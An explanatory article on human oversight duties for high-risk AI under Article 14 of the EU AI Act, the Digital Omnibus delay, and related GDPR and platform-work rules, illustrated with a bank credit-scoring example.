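# Human oversight of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act, and its cost in speed and in the use of large datasets

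## The EU's oversight rule and the efficiency argument against it

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, the final text was published in July 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and its provisions take effect in stages. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and leaves most AI systems largely unregulated. High-risk systems fall between these two groups and must meet strict requirements, including human oversight. Under Article 14, people who understand the system must be able to monitor it in use, override its outputs and stop it. Critics argue that human review slows down decisions a machine could make at once, and that it makes poor use of AI's main strength, finding patterns in data too large for a person to examine.

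### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The duties fall on two parties. A provider develops an AI system and places it on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Take a bank that lends to consumers and buys software which reads an applicant's income and payment history and returns a credit score. The software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the loan officer to whom the bank gives the job of watching the system is the overseer. If the system recommends a refusal and the officer approves the loan anyway, that is an override. (A bank that builds its own scoring system is provider and deployer at once.)

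The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first, under product safety law, covers systems that are products regulated by an EU law listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices, or safety components of such products. In either case, the product must also require assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, deciding on public benefits and scoring credit.

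A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. But this exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics from data about them. A credit score is a profile of a person's finances, so the bank cannot use the exemption.

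The high-risk category for credit scoring covers only some of the AI used in lending. In the European Commission's *Essential Services* examples, a system that turns payment behaviour and income into a score for a consumer credit or mortgage decision is high-risk, and so is a credit agency's system whose scores go to other lenders. Software that values the house behind a mortgage, software that tracks loans the bank has already granted, and a chatbot that explains the application form are not high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Essential Services Spotlight* that fraud detection has its own exception. A bank might therefore use several AI systems for a single mortgage and owe oversight under Article 14 for only one of them. The Commission's examples come from its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, open for comment until 23 July 2026.

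Article 14 obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim, in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 14*, is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", in particular risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, on matters such as data quality and accuracy. Oversight is a backstop, then. As for why anyone wanted one, the European Commission's *AI Act* overview points out that it is often impossible to discover why an AI system reached a particular decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system has treated a job applicant or a benefit claimant unfairly. The Commission thought existing law gave some protection against this, but too little. In the bank's case the worry is an applicant whom the system turns down for reasons that nobody at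 the bank can reconstruct. Somebody should have the knowledge to notice that something has gone wrong and the power to do something about it. (Whether that means looking at every application is a separate question, and a disputed one.)

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

As of December 2026 none of this binds the bank. The high-risk rules should have applied from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. Both dates moved with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. Annex III systems, including the credit scorer, now have until 2 December 2027, and Annex I systems until 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, the presidents of both signed on 8 July, and the regulation entered into force on 27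 July, three days after publication. (The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline puts the adoption at 29 May, but the footnotes of the regulation itself give the June dates.)

For many systems the rules will apply even later, because they cover a system already on the market only once its design changes significantly. If the software company first sells its scoring model in November 2027, the bank can keep using it without Article 14 applying until its design changes significantly, and so can another bank that buys a copy of the same model in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for private lenders. Lenders refit their credit models as the economy changes, so how long a model stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

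The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to the wording of Article 14, but the article's reach has changed for products. Where a product safety law in Section A of Annex I already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can now limit the Act's requirements for the systems concerned, including Article 14, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. Machinery is no longer directly subject to these requirements, and the Commission must instead write matching ones into the machinery regulation. The Act also used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, including overseers. It now requires them to take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level.

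The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for assessing conformity were not ready on time, which left companies facing "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has commissioned and then cited in its Official Journal, its system is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Without such a standard, the provider has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" requires, with no assurance that the regulator will agree.

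The Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament timeline, the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest are still in development, so providers do not yet have a harmonised standard on human oversight to follow.

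Civil society groups disagreed about the delay. In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), its response to the Commission's call for evidence, the civil liberties network Liberties wanted calls to "stop the clock" rejected outright. It also opposed any use of simplification to loosen the classification rule in Article 6. The EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, trade unions and other civil society organisations, supported tying the deadlines to the arrival of standards and stressed the need for human oversight. Each side has a reasonable case. A duty protects people badly if nobody knows how to fulfil it, but the delay gives companies sixteen more months to bring systems to market that will then be exempt from the rules until they are redesigned.

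### The argument in five premises

A later start date is no answer to someone who thinks the duty itself is a mistake. That person's argument needs five premises:

1. The law puts a person into the decisions.
2. A person slows them down.
3. The delay is costly.
4. A person cannot check patterns drawn from large datasets, so human review either discards those patterns or pushes firms towards simpler models.
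5. What oversight gives back is worth less than all this.

If all five are true, Article 14 makes Europeans worse off, and legislators should loosen or repeal it.

Applied to the bank, the argument would be roughly that the scoring system can answer an application in under a second, but Article 14 leads the bank to conclude that a loan officer must approve each answer before it counts. An arrangement in which no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it is called a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system decides by itself while the officer watches and can intervene. The first premise holds only if the law requires something close to a human in the loop, because an officer who only watches does not delay any loans.

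Requiring the officer to approve each case increases latency, the time from an application's arrival to its decision. It may also reduce throughput, the number of applications the bank decides in a day, unless the bank hires enough officers to keep pace. Whether the delay matters depends on who is waiting. A couple applying for a 25-year mortgage can probably wait another day, but a shopper who wants credit at the checkout will pay some other way or leave.

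The complaint about patterns is different because more or faster officers would not resolve it. Suppose the system has learned that an odd combination of forty variables predicts repayment. An officer reading one applicant's file cannot confirm that. If she follows the score, it is hard to say what her review has added, and if she overrides it, the bank loses whatever the system had found. A bank that expects this may buy a cruder model that its officers can understand.

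The conclusion depends on some of these premises more than others. If Article 14 lets the bank issue most decisions without human review, the delays may be real, but Article 14 does not cause them. Even if people can use patterns they cannot verify, the objection that oversight is slow still stands. Someone could also accept every drawback listed and still want a loan officer involved, to protect applicants whom the system wrongly refuses. Both sides therefore have to weigh the drawbacks of oversight against that protection. The following sections test the premises in turn.

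### Who makes the argument

The fullest version of the efficiency argument is older than the AI Act. Wallace and Castro (2018) made it in *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, two months before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect. They criticized Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person in which no human has meaningful influence.

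Wallace and Castro stated nearly all of the five premises. They read Article 22 as requiring companies to have people review certain decisions. They argued that review is slow and takes skill, and that companies build AI to avoid slow and expensive human work. AI can also process quantities of data "too large for a human to comprehend", so a right to human review penalises the most capable systems. Companies would respond by using less data and simpler algorithms, or by giving up on AI. Wallace and Castro thought consumers would get little protection and sometimes worse decisions, because human judgement is often less accurate than the algorithm and more prone to bias. They wanted the EU to remove the right to human review altogether.

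This is thin evidence. Wallace and Castro argued from incentives that review is costly, and gave no figures for what a review costs or how long it takes. They were also writing about Article 22 of the GDPR, and somebody still has to argue that their reasoning applies to Article 14 of the AI Act. They wrote that scrutiny should fit the seriousness of the decision and not depend on whether a human or an algorithm made it. The Act partly follows that principle, since Annex III is an attempt to list serious decisions. But a bank whose staff score applicants by hand has no obligations under Article 14, which is the unequal treatment they objected to.

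Since the AI Act became law, the companies that have to pay for oversight have mostly complained about other things in the main industry papers of 2025 and 2026. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that says it represents more than 56,000 businesses, granted in its *Digital simplification package* (2025) that the Act could both lead innovation and ensure safety, but criticised its complexity and breadth. Its follow-up, *AI omnibus* (2026), is more specific. The association wanted the high-risk rules postponed, arguing that without standards, guidance and working authorities "compliance is not realistically possible". It wanted AI requirements for regulated products moved into the laws that already govern those products. It also listed provisions to delete: common specifications, the CE marking for high-risk systems, registration in the EU database, the power of national authorities to impose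 extra measures on compliant systems, and official access to source code. DIGITALEUROPE did not include Article 14 in this list or object to human oversight anywhere in the paper.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, took much the same position in June 2025. Its main demand on timing, in *AI Act Simplification*, was a delay of at least 24 months. Bitkom argued that companies often need more than a year to comply with a single standard, and that the high-risk rules involve about 35. The paper lists five provisions as unnecessary: common specifications, registration, the prescribed monitoring plan, source code access and additional national measures. Human oversight is not on the list. CCIA Europe (2026), which speaks for large technology companies, grouped its eight recommendations under deadlines, enforcement and simplification.

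It is harder to tell whether banks object to the oversight rule. AFME, the association of Europe's wholesale banks, took part in the Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*, which was about which systems belong in the high-risk category. A bank may well want its systems kept out of that category because it dislikes the duties that apply there, including oversight, but it may equally want to avoid the paperwork, and a dispute over classification does not show which.

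The Commission had invited complaints about the Act, and these associations named articles they wanted removed. Their silence about Article 14 suggests that their members do not think human oversight, such as review by a loan officer, seriously slows their business. It does not prove that industry is content with the article. A company can hardly estimate what oversight will cost until there is a standard for it, and lobbyists tend to press the demands they think they can win. The associations did win some of theirs. The Omnibus has fixed dates, where the Commission had wanted the power to bring them forward, and machinery has moved into its own sectoral law, as DIGITALEUROPE had asked.

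## Whether Article 14 requires a person to check every decision

The first premise of the efficiency argument is that the law requires a person to take part in the decisions. Most of Article 14, however, describes what a person must be able to do. Whether that implies a duty to check each case depends on a few phrases that officials and scholars interpret differently.

### What Article 14 asks of providers

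Article 14 has five paragraphs in the European Commission's consolidated text. Paragraph 1 sets out the basic duty to design systems, including their screens and controls, so that they can be "effectively overseen" while in use. Testing before sale is therefore not enough. The period of use is the system's working life rather than the moment of each decision. If a bank runs a credit scorer for five years, someone can oversee it throughout that time without opening every file.

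Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to reduce risk, including the risk from foreseeable misuse. At the bank, such misuse might involve branch staff changing an applicant's income entry until the score clears the cut-off.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider must identify them before the system goes on sale, and can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a button that holds a refusal letter before it leaves the bank, or instruct the bank to have a trained officer look at refusals based on incomplete data.

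Paragraph 4 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the loan officer who oversees the credit scorer, they might look like this:

- She understands what the system can and cannot do, and monitors it for anomalies. She knows that the model learned mostly from salaried applicants and is shaky on the self-employed. When refusals double on a Tuesday morning she notices, and finds that the feed of payment histories has broken.
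- She remains aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says. After two hundred sensible recommendations in a row, she knows that she may wave through the next one.
- She interprets the output correctly. A low score is an estimate based on people with similar records, not a finding that this applicant will default.
- She can decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. If an applicant's missed payments turn out to be the bank's own booking error, she can approve the loan, or withdraw a refusal that has already gone out.
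- She can stop the system and leave it in a safe state. With the feed broken, she halts the scoring and applications wait for staff. (Refusing everybody until the feed is back would also be a halt, but hardly a safe one.)

Under paragraph 4, the provider must deliver a system with which the officer is "enabled" to do these things, but the paragraph does not say how often she must do them. Article 14 therefore creates a duty to make intervention possible rather than a duty to intervene.

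Two details of the wording support this. Article 14 mentions reversing an output, which means undoing something that has already taken effect, and this would rarely be necessary if a person had to check every output first. It also warns about automation bias "in particular" for systems that inform decisions taken by people, so the drafters also had in mind high-risk systems that do more than advise.

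Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene" and, where appropriate, for operating limits that the system cannot override. The word "if" is consistent with an officer who only watches, but it is weak evidence that Article 14 allows this, because an officer who signs off every loan also decides each time whether to intervene. A recital also guides interpretation without creating duties.

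### Two people for each biometric match

Paragraph 5 sets a different rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose data protection law allows a stadium's cameras to compare 40,000 faces with a list of banned supporters, and they report three matches. Two people must each confirm a match before the stewards turn anyone away. Nobody has to look at the other 39,997 faces, so even the Act's strictest oversight rule applies only to outputs that somebody wants to act on.

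According to the recital, the rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. The two checkers may come from different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system. This is the one place where the legislators made people wait for a human check, and they did consider speed. The recital says that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delays, and that it can be enough for the system's logs to record both checks automatically.

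The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border guards, who are obvious users of this technology, could therefore have a lighter duty than a stadium operator.

Paragraph 5 suggests that Article 14 does not require a person to check every decision made with other high-risk systems. It allows no action "unless" people have confirmed the output, and the Article has no similar rule for credit scores, job applications or exam marks. The recital calls paragraph 5 an "enhanced" requirement, which could mean that a single check is already implied for every high-risk system and that paragraph 5 only adds a second checker. On that reading, though, it is odd that the drafters spelled out the ban on acting before confirmation only in paragraph 5.

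### What the bank itself must do

Article 14 mostly addresses the software company. The bank's duties are in Article 26, which requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, also lists duties to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and to suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

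The duty to suspend is the closest Article 26 comes to a duty to intervene, and it applies to the system as a whole. A bank that discovers its credit-scoring system is malfunctioning must stop using it, but Article 26 does not require the bank to reopen a particular refusal that looks doubtful.

Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, but it obliges them to follow the provider's instructions for use. Case-by-case review can therefore become binding on the bank even if Article 14 does not impose it. If the software company's instructions call for an officer to confirm every refusal, the bank must comply. A provider worried about its own liability might well include that instruction, since the bank would pay the officers.

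Article 27, as adopted in 2024, requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that score consumers' credit or use AI to price life and health insurance, so the bank is among them. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how the deployer will carry out human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs. The bank must therefore describe its oversight arrangement in writing, but Article 27 does not require a particular one.

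### The same credit scorer, in the loop and on the loop

People use "human in the loop" for many arrangements, from someone labelling training data to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a test based on the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if it can but they are able to intervene.

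The bank's officer is in the loop if applications pile up when she is off sick and nobody replaces her, and on the loop if decisions keep going out. The classification doesn't depend on how carefully she works. A compulsory sign-off puts her in the loop even if she clicks "approve" without reading, and a right to veto within an hour puts her on the loop even if she studies every file. Baum and Laux note that a well-known scale of automation puts approval and the time-limited veto on neighbouring levels, as if one were just slightly more automated than the other.

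They also divide the on-the-loop role by timing. The overseer can watch live, review afterwards, or set limits in advance. For the credit scorer, that gives four basic arrangements:

| Arrangement | What happens to an application | What the officer can change |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The system proposes a refusal, and nothing goes out until the officer confirms or overrides it | Every decision, before it takes effect |
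| On the loop, live | The system decides, and the letter goes out after an hour unless the officer holds it | Any decision she catches in time |
| On the loop, afterwards | The letter goes out at once, and the officer goes through the week's decisions on Friday | The cut-off and future use of the model; past applicants get at best a late correction |
| On the loop, in advance | The system decides alone, but only within limits such as a maximum loan of €10,000 | The limits |

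Banks can use selective review, which puts a person in the loop for only some decisions, with a rule determining which ones. For example, a bank might require an officer to approve only loans above €10,000.

The efficiency argument is about the arrangement in the first row. The live version in the second row delays each letter by an hour, but an officer does not have to attend to each file. The arrangements in the last two rows cause almost no delay. If Article 14 permits these, the first premise is false as a general claim about high-risk AI.

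### Able to intervene, or judging each output

Baum and Laux think Article 14 allows a person to be "on the loop", overseeing a system without checking every decision, at least when that person is properly prepared. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor a system, and in a position to intervene when necessary, to reduce its risks substantially. She can do that "without being involved in every individual decision". On their account, a capable officer on the loop may protect applicants better than one in the loop who approves everything.

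This clarification is useful, but it has limits as legal authority. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. Their conclusion also follows partly from their definition of oversight as something done from outside the decision process. They have shown that the reading is coherent, but not that a court would adopt it.

Bauer (2026) says more bluntly, in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system but does not require a person to be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, makes this remark in passing in a paper about how far courts will enforce penalty clauses in contracts.

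According to the paper, outsiders can hardly see whether someone is able to override a system. A regulator can see that the bank appointed an officer and trained her, but that is poor evidence that she could catch a bad refusal. This may push companies to have a person review every decision, which Article 14 does not require, because a signature on every file is easy to show an inspector, even though it doesn't prove that the signer checked the decision.

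The other reading starts from settings where a person makes the decision anyway. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) considers courts that give judges high-risk decision support systems and may rely on those same judges for the oversight that the Act requires. A judge who reviews each output and decides whether to override, disregard or defer to it is then both decision-maker and overseer, and oversight happens case by case.

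That is a plausible account of how courts would organise themselves, but it gives little support to the first premise. The judge looks at every case because deciding cases is the judge's job, and would still read every file if the court scrapped the software. Article 14 affects what the judge must understand about the output, but it is not the reason the judge reviews each case. The same is true of a bank where officers have always decided on mortgages and now also see a score on the screen.

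The studies of judges do not treat case-by-case review as sufficient either. *Judges-in-the-loop?* concludes that the task is too big for these judges alone and proposes another way of involving them. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) reaches a similar view because judges may lack full control over the systems they use, and it argues for dedicated oversight bodies.

Baum and Laux explain that the double role is awkward because someone who has to act for the process to work is part of it, and may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest having someone else watch for patterns across cases, or designing the system to show where the decision-maker departs from an independent benchmark. At the bank, an officer who approves loans all day could miss that the scorer has started giving one group of applicants lower scores, while a colleague comparing refusal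 rates might notice it quickly.

### Spain's case for checking each decision

AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, supports case-by-case review. Its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) describes the human in the loop as the level "usually recommended" for high-risk uses, even when the volume is high. It does not particularly recommend the human on the loop, because the harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. In its two invented examples, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose that a smart insulin pump proposes, and a public official confirms the amount of aid for each family.

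A bank operating in Spain would be unwise to ignore this. But the guide is not binding, and it lets the deployer choose the level of autonomy. It also says that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable.

AESIA also uses "on the loop" more narrowly than Baum and Laux do, to mean intervention after the system has acted. Its objection therefore applies when an officer reviews the week's refusals on Friday, but not when the officer can hold a refusal letter before it goes out. The objection is also weaker when the harm is easier to reverse. It is strong for a dose of insulin, which nobody can withdraw once the patient has injected it, and weaker for a loan refusal, which the bank can withdraw, although the applicant may have lost the house by then.

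### Testing both readings on the text

Whether "effectively overseen" requires a person to check every decision depends on the system, because effectiveness presumably means success at the aim in paragraph 2, reducing risk. If a single wrong output can kill someone and there is time to check it, a review at the end of the week would be useless, and the article may well require approval before the output is used. The same reasoning cannot require approval of every output of every system, because for some systems other measures will reduce the risk as well or better. Approval also does not make oversight effective if an officer confirms a thousand scores a day without reading them.

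The paragraph gives the overseer the power to step in anywhere, without requiring them to step in everywhere. The strongest support for the case-by-case reading is the phrase "in any particular situation". One could argue that every application is a particular situation, and that nobody can decide whether to use an output in a particular situation without considering that situation.

The phrase does rule something out, though. Suppose the bank's officer receives only a monthly table of refusal and default rates, and cannot open an individual file. That is aggregate monitoring, oversight of patterns across many decisions, and by itself it would not let her override anyone's refusal. To satisfy paragraph 4, the bank's system would normally need to let her find a case, look into it and change the result while the change still matters to the applicant. (Normally, because "as appropriate and proportionate"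 qualifies this ability too.)

So Article 14 seems to require more than monitoring overall statistics but, for most systems, less than having a person approve every decision. How much oversight a system needs within that range depends on how much damage a wrong decision does and how easily someone can undo it.

The article's history fits this reading. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, recounts that the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI already distinguished the human in the loop from the human on the loop. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) reports that the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI then listed several possible forms of oversight. A person could validate an output before it took effect, review it afterwards, or monitor the system live with the power to shut it down, or designers could build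 limits into the system. The White Paper's example of later review was an AI system that rejects a credit card application, which a person could then review. That is very close to the bank's case, and the Commission did not think a person had to approve the decision before it took effect.

Some of the history supports reading Article 14 as requiring a person to approve every decision. Griesel and Matschak report that in 2021 the Commission said AI should never be a stand-alone decision-maker in law enforcement, migration and asylum. But that was a policy statement, and the legislators did not write it into Article 14. They even allowed an exception to the two-person check in those same fields. Griesel and Matschak also argued in 2024, before the Act was final, that there is limited room to choose light measures because the Act applies its oversight duties only to systems already classed as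 high-risk. This is a good reason to expect demanding oversight, but it does not show that Article 14 requires prior approval.

### What guidelines and standards have settled by late 2026

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. They leave compliance with the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, to later guidelines.

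Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it does not change what the system is for (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox adds, in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, that the draft treats human oversight as a prerequisite for complying with Article 14. Bauer describes the draft more narrowly, as saying that a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if they cannot in fact overturn its output. That would suggest that a person who can overturn the output could take the system out of that class, which the quoted sentence rules out.

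This removes one possible reason for the bank to have an officer review every decision. Her approval would not exempt the credit scorer from the high-risk rules, so the bank would pay for the review and still have to meet all the other requirements.

The Commission's plans for 2026 included guidelines on the high-risk requirements, on the duties of providers and deployers, and on a template for the fundamental rights assessment, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. A provider would expect to learn from the first two whether live monitoring is enough for a credit scorer.

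The European standards bodies have got further. Human oversight now has its own draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, according to the listing by Germany's standards institute, DIN (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Earlier plans had put oversight in a joint standard with logging and transparency. DIN reports that the draft came out on 7 August 2026 and that the public could comment until 7 October.

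The draft standard's table of contents lists three categories of oversight measure, which are retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, but not approval of each output before it takes effect. The exception is again remote biometric identification, for which the draft has a clause on technically preventing unreviewed identifications. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The headings are only a rough guide to the requirements, and the text may change after the comments, but the drafters have clearly not organised the standard around a person who approves every decision.

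The draft will probably leave much for the bank to work out. DIN describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and as not specific to any sector. Such a standard can require the software company to provide a working override function, but it is unlikely to specify what share of refusals a loan officer should review, or how soon.

Any standard can also only partly define "effective" oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts oversight with requirements such as documentation and cybersecurity, for which regulators can set thresholds and checklists. An inspector can check that a system has a stop button, but not whether the person overseeing it would press it in time. Baum and Laux see the same difficulty, since there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

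European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to secure more transparency in how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026). Even a finished standard would give providers only a presumption that they comply. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of Article 14. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so a judgment on the credit scorer is probably years away.

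## EU rules that do require a person in individual decisions

Even before December 2027, the bank owes its applicants human involvement under the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018 and which the AI Act leaves intact. Article 22 of the GDPR, which Wallace and Castro criticized, covers individual decisions. Some of the burden that critics now blame on the AI Act therefore comes from the GDPR and would remain if legislators repealed Article 14 of the AI Act.

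### When Article 22 of the GDPR applies

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's housing benefit has a legal effect. Refusing a loan does not change the applicant's legal position, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that Article 22 covers. The article does not cover decisions with minor effects, such as film recommendations.

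AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the rule as a general ban. The Court of Justice reads it that way too, so the bank breaks the law by sending the refusal, whether or not the applicant complains. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. A lender would argue that it cannot grant a loan without assessing the borrower.
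- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards of its own.
- The person has explicitly consented. Consent must be free, so in practice the bank would need another route for applicants who say no.

A bank that uses the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

Most lenders would prefer the contract exception, but its reach is uncertain. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that automation is not "necessary" if another effective and less intrusive method exists. But in their own example, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may use software alone to sift out the irrelevant ones, because no other way is practical. The authorities thus more or less accept the efficiency argument, though a bank with forty mortgage applications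 a week would struggle to make it.

So the bank can lawfully give an officer real influence over each decision before it goes out, or it can rely on an exception, let the system decide, and keep an officer available for people who object. If the system refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants and 15 of those refused contest the decision, the officer reads 15 files under the second option.

### Why a signature is not enough

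Because the rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, an organisation might try to avoid it by having somebody click "confirm" on every refusal. Under the authorities' guidelines, a person who routinely applies the system's result without any actual influence on it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

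Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over alleged fraud argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that its staff had made the decisions. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic.

So an officer whose compulsory click puts her in the loop by Baum and Laux's test may still not count as human involvement under the GDPR. In that case the refusal is solely automated, and Article 22 applies even though the bank has paid for her time. It is harder to say how the bank could prove that she has real influence. If officers have changed none of 5,000 refusals, a court will probably be suspicious, but a low override rate may also mean that the scorer is good.

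### SCHUFA: a score can be the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A lender rejected an applicant, whom the Court of Justice calls OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency for the data behind the score and for the deletion of entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 of the GDPR covered the score.

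On 7 December 2023 the Court held, in case C-634/21, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court was worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from either company. The agency would not owe one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was produced.

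The Court set no percentage for "strongly". The Wiesbaden judges had found that a poor score leads to refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases, so that degree of reliance is enough. A lender that treats the score as one factor among several may fall outside the rule, but the exact threshold is unknown.

There is an awkward incentive here. The better a score predicts, the more closely sensible lenders will follow it, and the more likely it is to count as a solely automated decision. The agency then needs one of the three exceptions itself, and usually it has no contract with the applicant. (The Court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.)

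SCHUFA involved two organisations, whereas the bank in the running example operates its own scorer. It is therefore less settled whether "draws strongly" is also the test when an officer reads a score inside one bank. But the guidelines require the officer to have actual influence on the decision, which produces much the same result.

### What the bank has to explain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer wanted to know why, but the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, cited trade secrecy.

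The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can follow. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. In the bank's case, the explanation might be "with two more years of business accounts, your score would have passed the cut-off". If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

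The explanations are required because people can hardly contest a decision they do not understand. Software could draft these explanations without anyone reading the file, so the judgment adds little time per applicant, but it may well affect which models the bank is willing to use.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

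Unlike the right in Article 22, this right does not depend on the decision being solely automated, so an applicant can use it even if an officer genuinely weighed the score before refusing them. However, it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and it entitles the applicant to an explanation but not to a review of the decision. Because it covers only high-risk systems, applicants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

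### Decisions that only a human may take

EU labour law goes further than either regulation. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, regulates the algorithms that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use to hire and dismiss workers, assign jobs and set pay. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

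Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to oversee the effects of individual automated decisions and, at least every two years, to evaluate those effects with workers' representatives. Platforms must have enough staff for this work, and the staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the system. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job, whereas the AI Act gives the bank's loan officer no such protection.

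Under Article 11, a worker can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must give written reasons for serious decisions, such as a refusal to pay. The worker can then ask for a review and must receive a written reply with reasons within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

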